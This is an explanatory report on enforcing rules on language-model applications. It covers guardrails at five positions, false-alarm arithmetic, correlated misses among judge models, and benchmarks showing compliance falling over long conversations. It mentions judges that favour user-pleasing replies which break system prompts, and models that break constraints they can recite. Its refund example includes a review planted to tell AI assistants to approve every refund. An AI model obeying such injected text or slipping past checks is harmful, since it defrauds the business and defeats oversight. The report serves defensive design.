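# Enforcing strict requirements on language models from outside the model: filters, monitoring and risk by application

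## Rules for a language model and the places to enforce them

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies build applications on such models, including customer-service assistants, tutoring programs and agents that operate other software, and most of these applications must follow rules. For example, a bank may forbid its assistant to recommend shares. The developer usually writes such rules in plain language in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. The model follows them most of the time. Where that is not enough, developers add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can allow, rewrite, block or escalate an input, an output or an action.

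### How a model receives its rules

For each new reply, the application sends a chat model one long text containing the system prompt, every user message and earlier reply in order, and any documents or tool results the application has fetched. The application's rules have to be in this text because the model normally has no separate memory for them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a model's input as the entire conversation history. At the fiftieth turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the input therefore includes fifty user messages and forty-nine replies along with the system prompt.

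The model uses this text to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. An instruction such as "never discuss competitors" works by being part of the text. Training has taught the model to give a low probability to words that would break an instruction, but that probability is not zero, and the rest of the conversation also affects it. It can rise if a user has asked five times, or if an earlier reply has already named a competitor. A developer can set the software to always pick the most probable token. This makes replies more repeatable, but it does not help when the most probable token breaks the rule.

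Rules can also conflict with other instructions the model receives. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the system prompt the highest authority, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool results. In its example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, but an email that the model reads through a tool contains an implied request to share them. The model should treat the email as information and not act on the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar "chain of command" among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

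Models learn this ranking in training but apply it imperfectly. A model can give the user's request too much weight internally, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). OpenAI concedes that its production models do not fully follow its specification. It explains that training can lag behind the written rules or accidentally teach the opposite, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. It adds that a model may have produced the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and so behave differently in new situations.

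Firmer wording in a system prompt is of limited help. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a system prompt changes a model's general readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Four kinds of requirement

A requirement is a rule the application must keep. Take an online shop whose assistant answers customers and can issue refunds. The shop might impose these four:

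- Format: every refund request goes to the accounts department as a record with exactly three fields, for order number, amount and reason.
- Prohibition: the assistant never comments on a competitor's products.
- Procedure: the assistant confirms the customer's identity before it changes an order.
- Safety: if a customer writes about suicide, the assistant gives the number of a crisis line and passes the conversation to a person.

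Different kinds of rules call for different checks. An ordinary program can always tell correctly whether a record has the required three fields. A prohibition on mentioning competitors concerns meaning. A list of their names catches the obvious cases but misses "the place across the street", so the developer will probably want a classifier, a model that scores a text for a category and flags it above a set threshold. A procedure concerns the order of events. Changing an order is correct after the identity check and wrong before it, and nobody can tell from the final message which happened first. Safety rules protect people from harm. The messages that break them are often rare and indirectly worded, and a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Some rules are of two kinds, such as "Never recommend a dose of medicine", which is both a prohibition and a safety rule.

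### Five positions and four verdicts

The chip company NVIDIA developed an early toolkit for such checks. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes open-source software that acts as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write their rules, which the toolkit calls rails, in a small modelling language named Colang, and the same rules work with different models. The paper's examples cover all four kinds of requirement: extracting structured data, avoiding politics, following a fixed dialogue path and blocking harmful content. The toolkit has since grown, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists rails at five stages (input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output), which correspond closely to the five positions below.

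Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that order 4471 never arrived, asks for $180 back and pastes in a card number.

The input guardrail rewrites the message before it reaches the model, replacing the card number with a placeholder and leaving the rest unchanged.

Next the application retrieves the refund policy, the carrier's tracking notes and a page of customer reviews from its files. Somebody has planted a sentence in the reviews telling AI assistants to approve every refund. A guardrail on retrieved documents blocks that page, and the model works from the other two documents.

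The model now makes a tool call, a request to run an outside function, here the one that issues refunds. The call may be well formed and still break the shop's rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking tool calls, treats form and permission as separate questions, because permission may depend on the state of the database, earlier actions or whether somebody has already attempted the same operation. The shop therefore uses a policy checker, software that decides from written rules and trusted records whether a tool call may run. The refund amount matches the order but exceeds the shop's $100 limit for automatic refunds, so the checker sends the case to an employee. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows how a developer can build this step. The run pauses before the tool executes, the application stores the run's state, and the same run resumes once a person has approved or rejected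 the action.

The employee approves. The model drafts a reply saying that the money will arrive within five days. The output guardrail checks the reply against the refund policy and allows it because it is consistent with the policy.

At the fifth position, a guardrail checks the whole conversation. It can confirm that the identity check came before the refund, or detect that the customer acknowledged receiving the parcel six turns earlier. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a second model judges the complete history before the agent answers each user message. Safety rules also need to cover the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues.

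Products offer different sets of verdicts. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* provides allow, block and "transform" (rewrite). It has no built-in verdict for escalation, so developers who want a person to review a case have to write that step themselves. *MAS-Guard* (2026) can allow an event, block it, ask the user to confirm, or let it through and send the agent feedback so that it can correct its course. When its guardrails disagree, it applies the strictest verdict.

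A guardrail protects only the traffic that passes through it. OpenAI warns developers who chain several agents that input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that writes the final answer. It advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. NVIDIA notes that its rewrites do not apply to replies that the application streams to the user as the model writes them. If a check crashes, OpenAI's Guardrails library lets the message through by default, and the developer has to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead. That default would be a poor choice for the shop's rule about suicide. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0, output checks on streamed replies now fail closed, meaning that a broken check stops the reply. The same version can run input and output checks without generating a reply.

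Checks also add delay and expense. The 2023 toolkit called the model three times in sequence to label what the user wanted, choose the next step and write the reply. Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and delay at about three times those of a plain call. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, developers can now run independent checks in parallel. The document warns against doing so when a check rewrites the input, since the result can depend on which check finishes first.

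### Small error rates over many replies

The compliance rate is the share of replies that meet a given requirement. If each reply complies with probability p, and errors are independent, a conversation of n replies has no violations with probability pⁿ. At a compliance rate of 99%, the probability for fifty replies is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly two in five conversations of that length contain at least one violation. At 99.9%, about 95% of them have no violations. A developer who wants 99% of fifty-reply conversations to finish without a violation needs a compliance rate of about 99.98%, or one violation in 5,000 replies.

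The 61% is a reference point rather than a forecast, because it relies on the strong assumption that violations are independent across turns. With the same average of 99% compliance at every turn, the share of clean conversations could be anywhere from 50%, if no conversation had more than one violation, to 99%, if the violations all fell in the same few conversations, such as those with one especially persistent kind of user. The calculation also assumes a constant compliance rate. In practice, the rate often falls as a conversation grows, in which case a rate measured on first replies overstates compliance over the whole conversation.

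### Rare violations and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a check detects violations. Recall is the share of real violations it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items it wrongly flags. The person reading the flags cares about how many of them are right, which also depends on how common violations are.

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is a violation, and a check has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In 100,000 messages, the check catches 95 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable messages. About 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

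Real base rates vary widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a rate of roughly 8% for malicious queries to deployed models, and at that rate about 89% of the same check's flags would be right. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the check's flags would be right. The effect also occurs outside safety. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect faulty citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

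Published test results can make a filter's blocks look more accurate than they would be in use, because researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of good and bad cases. Rebedea and colleagues did so in 2023. With input and output checks around GPT-3.5-turbo, their system blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, it blocked 93% of harmful requests. About 98% of the requests blocked with the checks were harmful on that balanced set. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 5% of blocked requests would be harmful at the same block rates.

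A check can still be useful when only a low share of its flags are correct, but the low share limits what the developer can sensibly do in response to a flag. Sending a thousand harmless messages to a slower, more careful second check does much less harm than cutting off a thousand customers.

### Checks that miss the same cases

A second check is also the usual remedy for missed violations. If each of two checks misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. That figure holds only if the second check catches the violations the first one missed as often as it catches violations in general. Often it doesn't, because what made a violation hard for one check to catch makes it hard for the other.

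In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a guardrail ought to block. Two of the checks were language models acting as judges, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang also paired one of the judges with a layer of 174 fixed text patterns, which missed 13.4% alone. The judge and the patterns both missed the same 1.3% of actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

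Yang compares such pairs by calculating how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. It is about 1.3 for the two judges and about 2 for the judge combined with the text patterns. Using judges from different vendors brought no clear improvement.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment from long before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models from different providers also choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, according to work reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process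 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

A judge model can also share a weakness with the model it checks. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when the system prompt and the user conflict, judge models tend to prefer the reply that pleases the user but breaks the system prompt. The same conflict may therefore lead the assistant to break a rule and the judge to approve the reply.

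There is a good case for mixing different kinds of check, within limits. Yang found no sign that the text patterns and the judges failed together, but could not establish that they were independent, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. The patterns missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if sending a case to a human reviewer counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure applies only if the developer has a reviewer to handle those cases.

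## Fifty-turn tests: how far compliance falls

The pⁿ calculation in the previous section assumed a constant compliance rate over a conversation. Several research groups have tested this assumption by stating a rule at the start and checking the replies many turns later. The most detailed fifty-turn test is *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026). Across eleven models, compliance with a single rule fell by an average of 26 percentage points between the first turn and the fiftieth, and it fell further when several rules applied. Tests with other models and other kinds of rule mostly found smaller falls, and one study of 200 turns found none.

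### Where the rules and conversations came from

Canaverde and colleagues wanted rules that people really give to chatbots, so they started from a public collection of a million of users' chatbot conversations from 2023. They had a language model extract every rule about the form of an answer (its language, style, layout or length) and left out rules about content. Simple filters then removed duplicates, unsafe wording and anything not in English.

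Three language models judged each remaining rule with three tests, each on 100 sample tasks. First, the rule had to make sense for at least 70% of the tasks, so "Answer in at most 100 words" passes and a demand for a Python function fails. Second, it had to require something that models do not do anyway. The team generated replies without stating the rule, and kept the rule only if every judge found that at least 70% of those replies broke it. Third, the judges had to agree on whether a reply followed the rule for at least 70% of the tasks, which removed rules such as "Write a creative response". The 1,446 rules that passed all three tests include "Don't use any pronouns", "Communicate completely in Dutch" and "Always use emoticons in replies".

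For the conversations, a language model invented a day's activities for each of 200 fictional people and wrote 50 questions that the person might put to an assistant along the way. Each question stands on its own, and the simulated user never remarks on a broken rule. The team used every sequence of questions seven times and changed only the rules, which gives 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. These cover five patterns, which the paper calls regimes:

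- One rule, stated in the first message, applies throughout.
- Three compatible rules, all stated in the first message, apply throughout.
- A new rule replaces the old one every five turns, or every ten.
- A second and a third rule join the first, at intervals of five turns or ten.
- Additions and replacements arrive at random.

A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, checks each reply against one rule at a time. A reply passes only if it follows every rule in force at that turn. The compliance rate at turn 20, for example, is the share of the 200 conversations in which the twentieth reply passes.

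### The size of the fall

The table shows how many percentage points the compliance rate fell between turn 1 and turn 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall, and Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, had the largest fall in nearly every pattern.

| Rules | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 26.1 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Three throughout | 37.5 | 24.4 | 62.0 |
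| One, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 | 44.5 |
| One, rising to three at ten-turn intervals | 65.4 | 40.0 | 93.5 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 | 48.0 |

The falls of 26%, 38% and, for added rules, 63% are in percentage points, although the paper's text writes them with a percent sign. The detailed results list differences between the last turn and the first, and nearly all the figures for single models are whole or half numbers, as expected when subtracting one share of 200 conversations from another. The relative loss is larger for any model that starts below 100%. For example, a model that starts at 85% and loses 26 points has lost 31% of its compliance. The 63 for added rules appears to average the five-turn and ten-turn schedules, since the ten-turn schedule alone gives 65. The abstract's smaller figures for single rules and random changes (more than 11% and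 more than 9%) are close to Gemini's results rather than the average.

Part of the 65-point fall for added rules would appear even if conversation length had no effect. Those conversations have one rule in force at turn 1 and three at turn 50, and three rules are harder to keep than one at any length. The timing of the rules also seems to matter. On the five-turn schedule, the third rule arrives at turn 11, and from then on models do worse than in conversations that had three rules from the beginning.

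With three rules, even Gemini ended below 60% compliance in both settings. A small drop also doesn't mean that compliance is high. GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points with a single rule, less than Gemini, but only Gemini and the largest Qwen model stayed above 70% throughout when rules changed at random.

Replacing a rule restored compliance. When the user withdrew the old rule and stated a new one, at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, the average rate returned to its first-turn level. A model forty turns into a conversation can evidently follow a new rule about as well as it could at the start. The rate then dropped again, more steeply than it had after the first turn. By turn 50, only nine turns after the last replacement, models stood 22.7 points below where they began, nearly as far down as they were after 49 turns with an unchanged rule. The total length of the conversation therefore explains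 less than what has happened since the user stated the rule. (The next section takes up the causes, and how far repeating a rule helps.)

### Possible errors in the SEQUOR figures

The judge model makes mistakes, mostly by being too strict. To measure this, the team paired 500 rules with 500 tasks and had two commercial models write answers that kept each rule and answers that broke it. GPT-oss-120B wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers meant to keep the rule and wrongly passed 0.7% of those meant to break it. It gave no readable verdict on a few others. If c is the true compliance rate for one rule, the expected score is

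0.883c + 0.007(1 − c) = 0.007 + 0.876c.

The judge's errors make compliance look too low, since a model that always complied would score about 88%. They also make the fall look too small. Each percentage point of true loss appears as 0.876 points, so a measured fall of 26.1 points corresponds to a true fall of about 30. The judge receives only the reply and the rule, so the turn number and the earlier conversation cannot directly make its scoring stricter in later turns.

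The effect on compliance levels is stronger with three rules. If the judge's errors are independent, a reply that keeps all three rules gets three correct verdicts only about 69% of the time. The true error rate may be lower than 11.5%, though, because the team inspected only a subset of the test answers by hand, and some that were meant to keep a rule may have broken it. The table also suggests a lower rate. Gemma 3 4B lost 93.5 points, so it must have scored at least 93.5% at turn 1, which is more than a perfect model would average if the judge's error rate were 11.5%.

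A more serious worry is that some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation outgrew that limit, the test software kept only the most recent part, so the opening message with the rule could drop out. This probably happened to GPT-oss-120B. Its single-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, with a spread of 50,000 either way, and most of the models' windows hold between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Part of its 35.5-point fall may therefore come from missing text. But missing text does not explain the 40-point fall for Gemma 3 27B, whose conversations averaged 31,000 tokens, or the 30-point fall for Llama 3.3 70B, whose conversations averaged 28,000. Compliance also fell by an average of 27 points in the conversations with random changes, even though the user had stated every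 rule in force within the previous fifteen turns.

The choice of models limits the result more than the judge or the window does. None of the eleven was a frontier model. Ten have open weights, and the other, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is a lightweight commercial model. The results are hard to extrapolate to larger models because size helped in some patterns and not in others. With rules added every ten turns, the three Qwen models lost 71.5, 65.5 and 50 points, from smallest to largest. With one rule, they lost 12.5, 15 and 16 points, so the largest did slightly worse.

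SEQUOR's rules also differ from many that a developer would write, because they concern style and format and nearly every reply tests them. An assistant that stops following "Communicate completely in Dutch" fails in its next reply. A bank's assistant that stops following its rule against recommending shares can fail only when a customer asks about shares, and even then it may decline out of general caution. SEQUOR also excludes rules that models tend to keep without being told. The falls in compliance it reports are therefore a reasonable guide for a house style or a required phrase, but a poor one for a prohibition that seldom comes up.

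### Histories written in advance

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, avoided the judge problem by choosing rules that a program can check. Their benchmark, VerIFY, has 28 such rules. Some set a style, such as starting each response with the word "Indeed". Others forbid a word, in one case because it is a password. Half of the final questions are meant to make the model break its rule. For example, when the password is "green", the user asks what colour grass is on a sunny day.

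The researchers also controlled the history by assembling the earlier turns from existing question-and-answer pairs or everyday dialogues. They scored only the model's reply to the last message. In one version they edited all the earlier replies to follow the rule, in another they edited them all to break it, and in a third they left them unchanged. The table gives the two larger models' compliance rates with question-and-answer histories, in per cent, each based on 280 conversations.

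| Model | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Keep the rule | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unaltered | 62.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Break the rule | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Keep the rule | 77.1 | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Unaltered | 70.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Break the rule | 54.6 | 47.5 | 42.5 |

Llama's compliance rate fell by less than 6 points between ten turns and fifty when the earlier replies were compliant, but by 43 points when they broke the requirements. Gemma's rate fell by 14 and 12 points respectively, but at every length it was more than 20 points lower with a history of violations. Whether the earlier replies complied therefore matters at least as much as how many there are. In SEQUOR, the history consists of the model's own replies, so an early lapse becomes part of the input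 for every later turn. The 26-point average includes any resulting harm to compliance.

These fifty-turn conversations were only about 4,700 tokens long, roughly a ninth of the SEQUOR average, so compliance can fall long before a conversation fills a modern context window.

In VerIFY, Robinette and colleagues also ran the same conversations without ever stating the rule, a control that SEQUOR lacks. With unaltered histories, Llama 3 70B still "complied" 35.4% of the time at fifty turns, mainly because most answers happen not to contain a given forbidden word. Stating the rule raised the rate by only 14 points, to 49.3%. For the style rules alone, which a model rarely keeps by accident, the rate without the rule was 3.1%. With the rule, it fell from 44.6% at ten turns to 27.7% at fifty. A developer who measures compliance with a prohibition should run this control too, because much of the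 measured compliance may be accidental.

The four models in VerIFY are older than those in SEQUOR. Both benchmarks are also limited because they place the rule in a user's message rather than a system prompt. Robinette and colleagues list the absence of system prompts among the limitations of their work. Rules in a system prompt may last longer because of its higher authority, but neither experiment tests this.

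### Stronger models over a dozen turns

Tests of more capable models use shorter conversations and show much less decline. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user states one lasting rule, then asks related questions that make the rule awkward to follow. For example, the user demands exactly three bullet points, then asks for the pros and cons of several approaches. A reply succeeds only if it follows the rule and answers the question.

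The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62.4% of the time overall. Its rate fell 10 points between turn 3 and turn 12, but with about 25 test replies per model at each of these turns, that is a difference of two or three replies.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested fourteen models and detected no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. Models broke rules from early in the conversation no more often than recent ones. Adding rules did lower compliance, and most models passed only about a third as often with three simultaneous rules as with one. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on the tasks that a program could check but had ranked last in Zhu and Yuan's test, so a model's rank on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence about its rank on another. It satisfied every rule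 in only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. Xu and colleagues had kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all the rules in at least one of eight attempts, so the tasks were possible but not necessarily easy.

The results may be flat because some of the loss happens very early. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, limited answers to five sentences and ended each conversation with a question that invites a long answer, such as a request for the whole rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. Nine models kept the limit 76% of the time on average when the limit and the question came in the same message. When unrelated talk separated them, in conversations of 5 to 15 turns, the average was 40%. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 96% to 89%.

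Within the longer conversations, Myung found no steady trend. Compliance was 40% at five turns, 15% at eight and 25% at eleven, so most of the loss had occurred by the fifth turn. An experiment whose shortest conversation has four turns could miss such a drop entirely. A missed early drop cannot fully explain Zhu and Yuan's results, however, because their models were still at 91% at turn 3. These newer models seem better at keeping a single rule over a dozen turns, but Zhu and Yuan have only pilot runs on whether they keep it over fifty.

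### Two hundred turns of recall

The results of the longest test suggest the opposite of SEQUOR's. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave models twelve facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name and an order never to reveal a secret key. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. At each turn the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the twelve items.

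A DeepSeek model kept all twelve through 200 turns. GPT-4o kept all twelve until the researchers stopped its run at turn 142 for lack of time. When the user tried to change the project's name partway through, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu had expected the models to start forgetting after dozens of turns.

This was mostly a test of recall, as Ma and Liu acknowledge. The user repeatedly asks for the facts, and each summary adds another copy of them to the conversation, so by turn 100 the model can read them in its previous reply. The summaries may even have hidden the loss of the opening message, since they would have preserved the facts if the first turns had dropped out of the context window. Ma and Liu judged that the whole history would fit by assuming about 500 tokens per turn, but 400 to 800 English words usually make more tokens than that.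 The paper also seems to use a single conversation per model, whereas SEQUOR has 200 for each pattern of rules.

Recalling a rule and keeping it are different abilities. When Zhu and Yuan tested a reply, they also asked the model to state the rule, using a copy of the conversation so that the question could not serve as a reminder in the original. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had just broken. The share was 84.4% without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for many of the failures. Ma and Liu's result is therefore compatible with the SEQUOR result. A developer who checks a deployed assistant by asking it to recite its instructions will learn little about whether it still follows them.

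### Details that arrive over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, report that models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. This is a different failure from the one SEQUOR measures, though the two figures are easy to confuse. The tasks had known answers, such as writing a database query or solving a word problem. In one case, the user first asks for help finding large stores, then suggests defining size by the number of products, and only later adds that a large store has more products than average. The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models on six kinds of task.

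Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% when it was split into pieces, a drop of 25 points, or 28% in relative terms. The 39% in the abstract must come from another way of averaging, perhaps over the relative drops for each model and task. If anything, the scoring favoured the split version, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best attempt.

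Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times, so they could measure a model's aptitude separately from its unreliability. Aptitude is the model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do the tasks, but their results varied far more from run to run. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and keep building on it even after the user had supplied the correct information.

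In these conversations, the model starts with an incomplete requirement and commits to an answer before it has the rest. It doesn't stop following a standing rule. The drop already appears in two-turn conversations, so it isn't evidence of how compliance changes over fifty turns. It matters for applications in which customers explain their problem bit by bit, and developers should measure it separately from compliance with the system prompt.

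### Real conversations and the newest models

All the long tests described so far use simulated or assembled conversations. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulated user more realistic. The user moves between topics, and the conversation ends when the user's patience runs out instead of at a fixed turn. GPT-5 had the highest stability score, 66.4%, which was 5.59% ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and the differences between models became clearer as conversations grew longer. The score measures how well a model holds up over the whole conversation, so it cannot be compared with SEQUOR's drops in compliance from turn 1 to turn 50.

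*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests 22 configurations of frontier models on 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. The tasks measure, among other abilities, whether a model remembers rules and can hold back an action. GPT-5.5 did best. The headline results rank the models but do not show how well they follow a single rule from the first turn to the last.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also covers models from September 2026, tests models on messages from real users. Huang and colleagues wrote a code of conduct for chatbots that forbids them, among other things, to flatter users, claim human experiences or present themselves as a substitute for human company. They drew the test messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For a set of 229 conversations of two to five turns, each model received the real exchange up to a user's message and wrote the next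 reply. A second model judged the replies.

Violations were more common in the longer conversations than in replies to opening messages. Grok 4.7 broke 13.8% of the checks on opening messages and 20.1% in the longer conversations, while GPT-6 Astra broke 19.2% and 24.0%. These increases are not good evidence that compliance declines during a conversation. Huang and colleagues counted a check as broken if any of a model's replies in the conversation broke it, so a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If the chance of breaking a check stayed at 13.8% per reply and errors were independent, the rate over two replies would be 25.7%. They also selected conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been clean and a later one had not, which favours user messages that lead to violations late in a conversation. Since the code describes how a chatbot should behave by default,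 the results also do not show whether a model keeps a rule that a developer has given it.

Companies hold more relevant data, and OpenAI has published its own figures on long conversations with users in distress, which a later section covers. For ordinary rules, a search in early December 2026 found no fifty-turn compliance test of any model released since that summer. The 26-point average comes from small and open-weight models released between late 2024 and early 2026, so the corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is unknown.

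## A debugging session and a research brief: why rules lapse and what restores them

A drop in compliance can have several causes, which need different remedies. If a rule loses influence as more text follows it, repeating the rule should help. If the user's latest request leads the model to break the rule, the repeated rule has to outweigh that request. If the model copies lapses in its own earlier replies, a fresh conversation may work better. Two experiments from 2026 help separate these causes. In one, models debug a server while following eight formatting rules, and in the other, they develop a research proposal under a fixed brief.

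### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares rules that tell a model to leave something out (omission rules) with rules that tell it to put something in (commission rules). In each of the 4,416 trials, one of twelve models uses tools that return prepared logs and files to investigate why a fictional web application lost its connection to a cache. At turn 2, the user tells the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules, all of which a simple program can check. The three commission rules require the model to begin every response with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag and include the incident number. The five omission rules forbid bullet points, code blocks, headers, the first person and the word "however".

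From turn 6, the user only asks the model to continue investigating. The user requests a detailed summary of the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, and Gamage scores that reply. The experiment has three versions. The first adds no text to the conversation. The second adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens long. The third, which Gamage ran on only two models, adds padding about monitoring, similar in length and structure to the tool descriptions.

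In the main result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with omission rules fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with commission rules stayed at 100%. Gamage concludes that omission rules decay and commission rules persist. That would matter a great deal for security, because rules such as "never reveal credentials" are omission rules.

The results for individual rules support a narrower claim. The 73% and 33% figures are for the bullet-point rule alone, in the arm with no added text. The table gives percentage compliance in that arm at turns 5 and 25.

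| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with the audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
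| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Averaged over all five omission rules, Mistral's compliance fell from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16. Most of that loss came from bullet points, and most of the rest from code blocks. Qwen 3.5 left out the audit tag in more than half of its replies at every length, although including it is a commission rule. Across all six lengths and the first two arms, Qwen followed the commission rules 77% of the time and the omission rules 83% of the time, compared with 83% and 89% for Nemotron. So two of the three models that often broke rules followed the omission rules more often on average.

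Gemma 4 31B, the only other model with results for each rule, broke the bullet-point rule in 2 of its 363 trials and followed every other rule. For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a reply broke any rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onwards, so its compliance could not fall any further.

The model probably broke the bullet-point rule so often because the final request was for a detailed summary with a timeline, which lends itself to a list. Nothing in the request called for the word "however". How likely the task makes a violation may matter more than whether the rule is an omission or a commission.

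The model also received the rules in a file, although the paper describes them as system-prompt instructions. Text from a tool ranks below the system prompt, so the experiment does not measure how long rules in a system prompt last. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) offers some evidence on that from a randomized trial with human participants. The trial used a chatbot for guided reflection, whose system prompt limited the length of its replies. Early in a session, 82% of replies met the limit, and after the fifteenth turn 62% did.

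Context length predicted failures in Gamage's data, while turn number had a negligible effect once the analysis included context length in tokens (p = 0.78). However, padding had none of the effect that the tool descriptions had for Llama 3.3 70B, and 38% of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the content of the added text seems to matter as well as its length. Neither model is in the table, so the reason for Mistral's decline remains open.

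### A research brief under pressure

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, studied requests that tempt a model away from its instructions. The benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs. Each sets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample, and lists several forbidden changes. Seven models worked on the briefs in 2,116 runs under four conditions:

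- The model writes one complete proposal.
- The user says "Continue." for several turns before asking for the final proposal at turn 6.
- The user applies pressure over the same number of turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible".
- The user applies the same pressure but stops after turns 2 and 4 for a checkpoint, at which the model goes back over the brief.

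Like Zhu and Yuan, Kruthof copied the conversation after each of the first five turns and asked the model to restate the brief in the copy. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the shortfall came from a limit on output length that cut off some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

The final proposals were less faithful. Kruthof reports how often a model "knows but violates", meaning that its last restatement of the constraints was at least 80% accurate but its final proposal scored less than full marks for keeping them. The table gives this rate as a percentage for the pressure condition, with two judge models.

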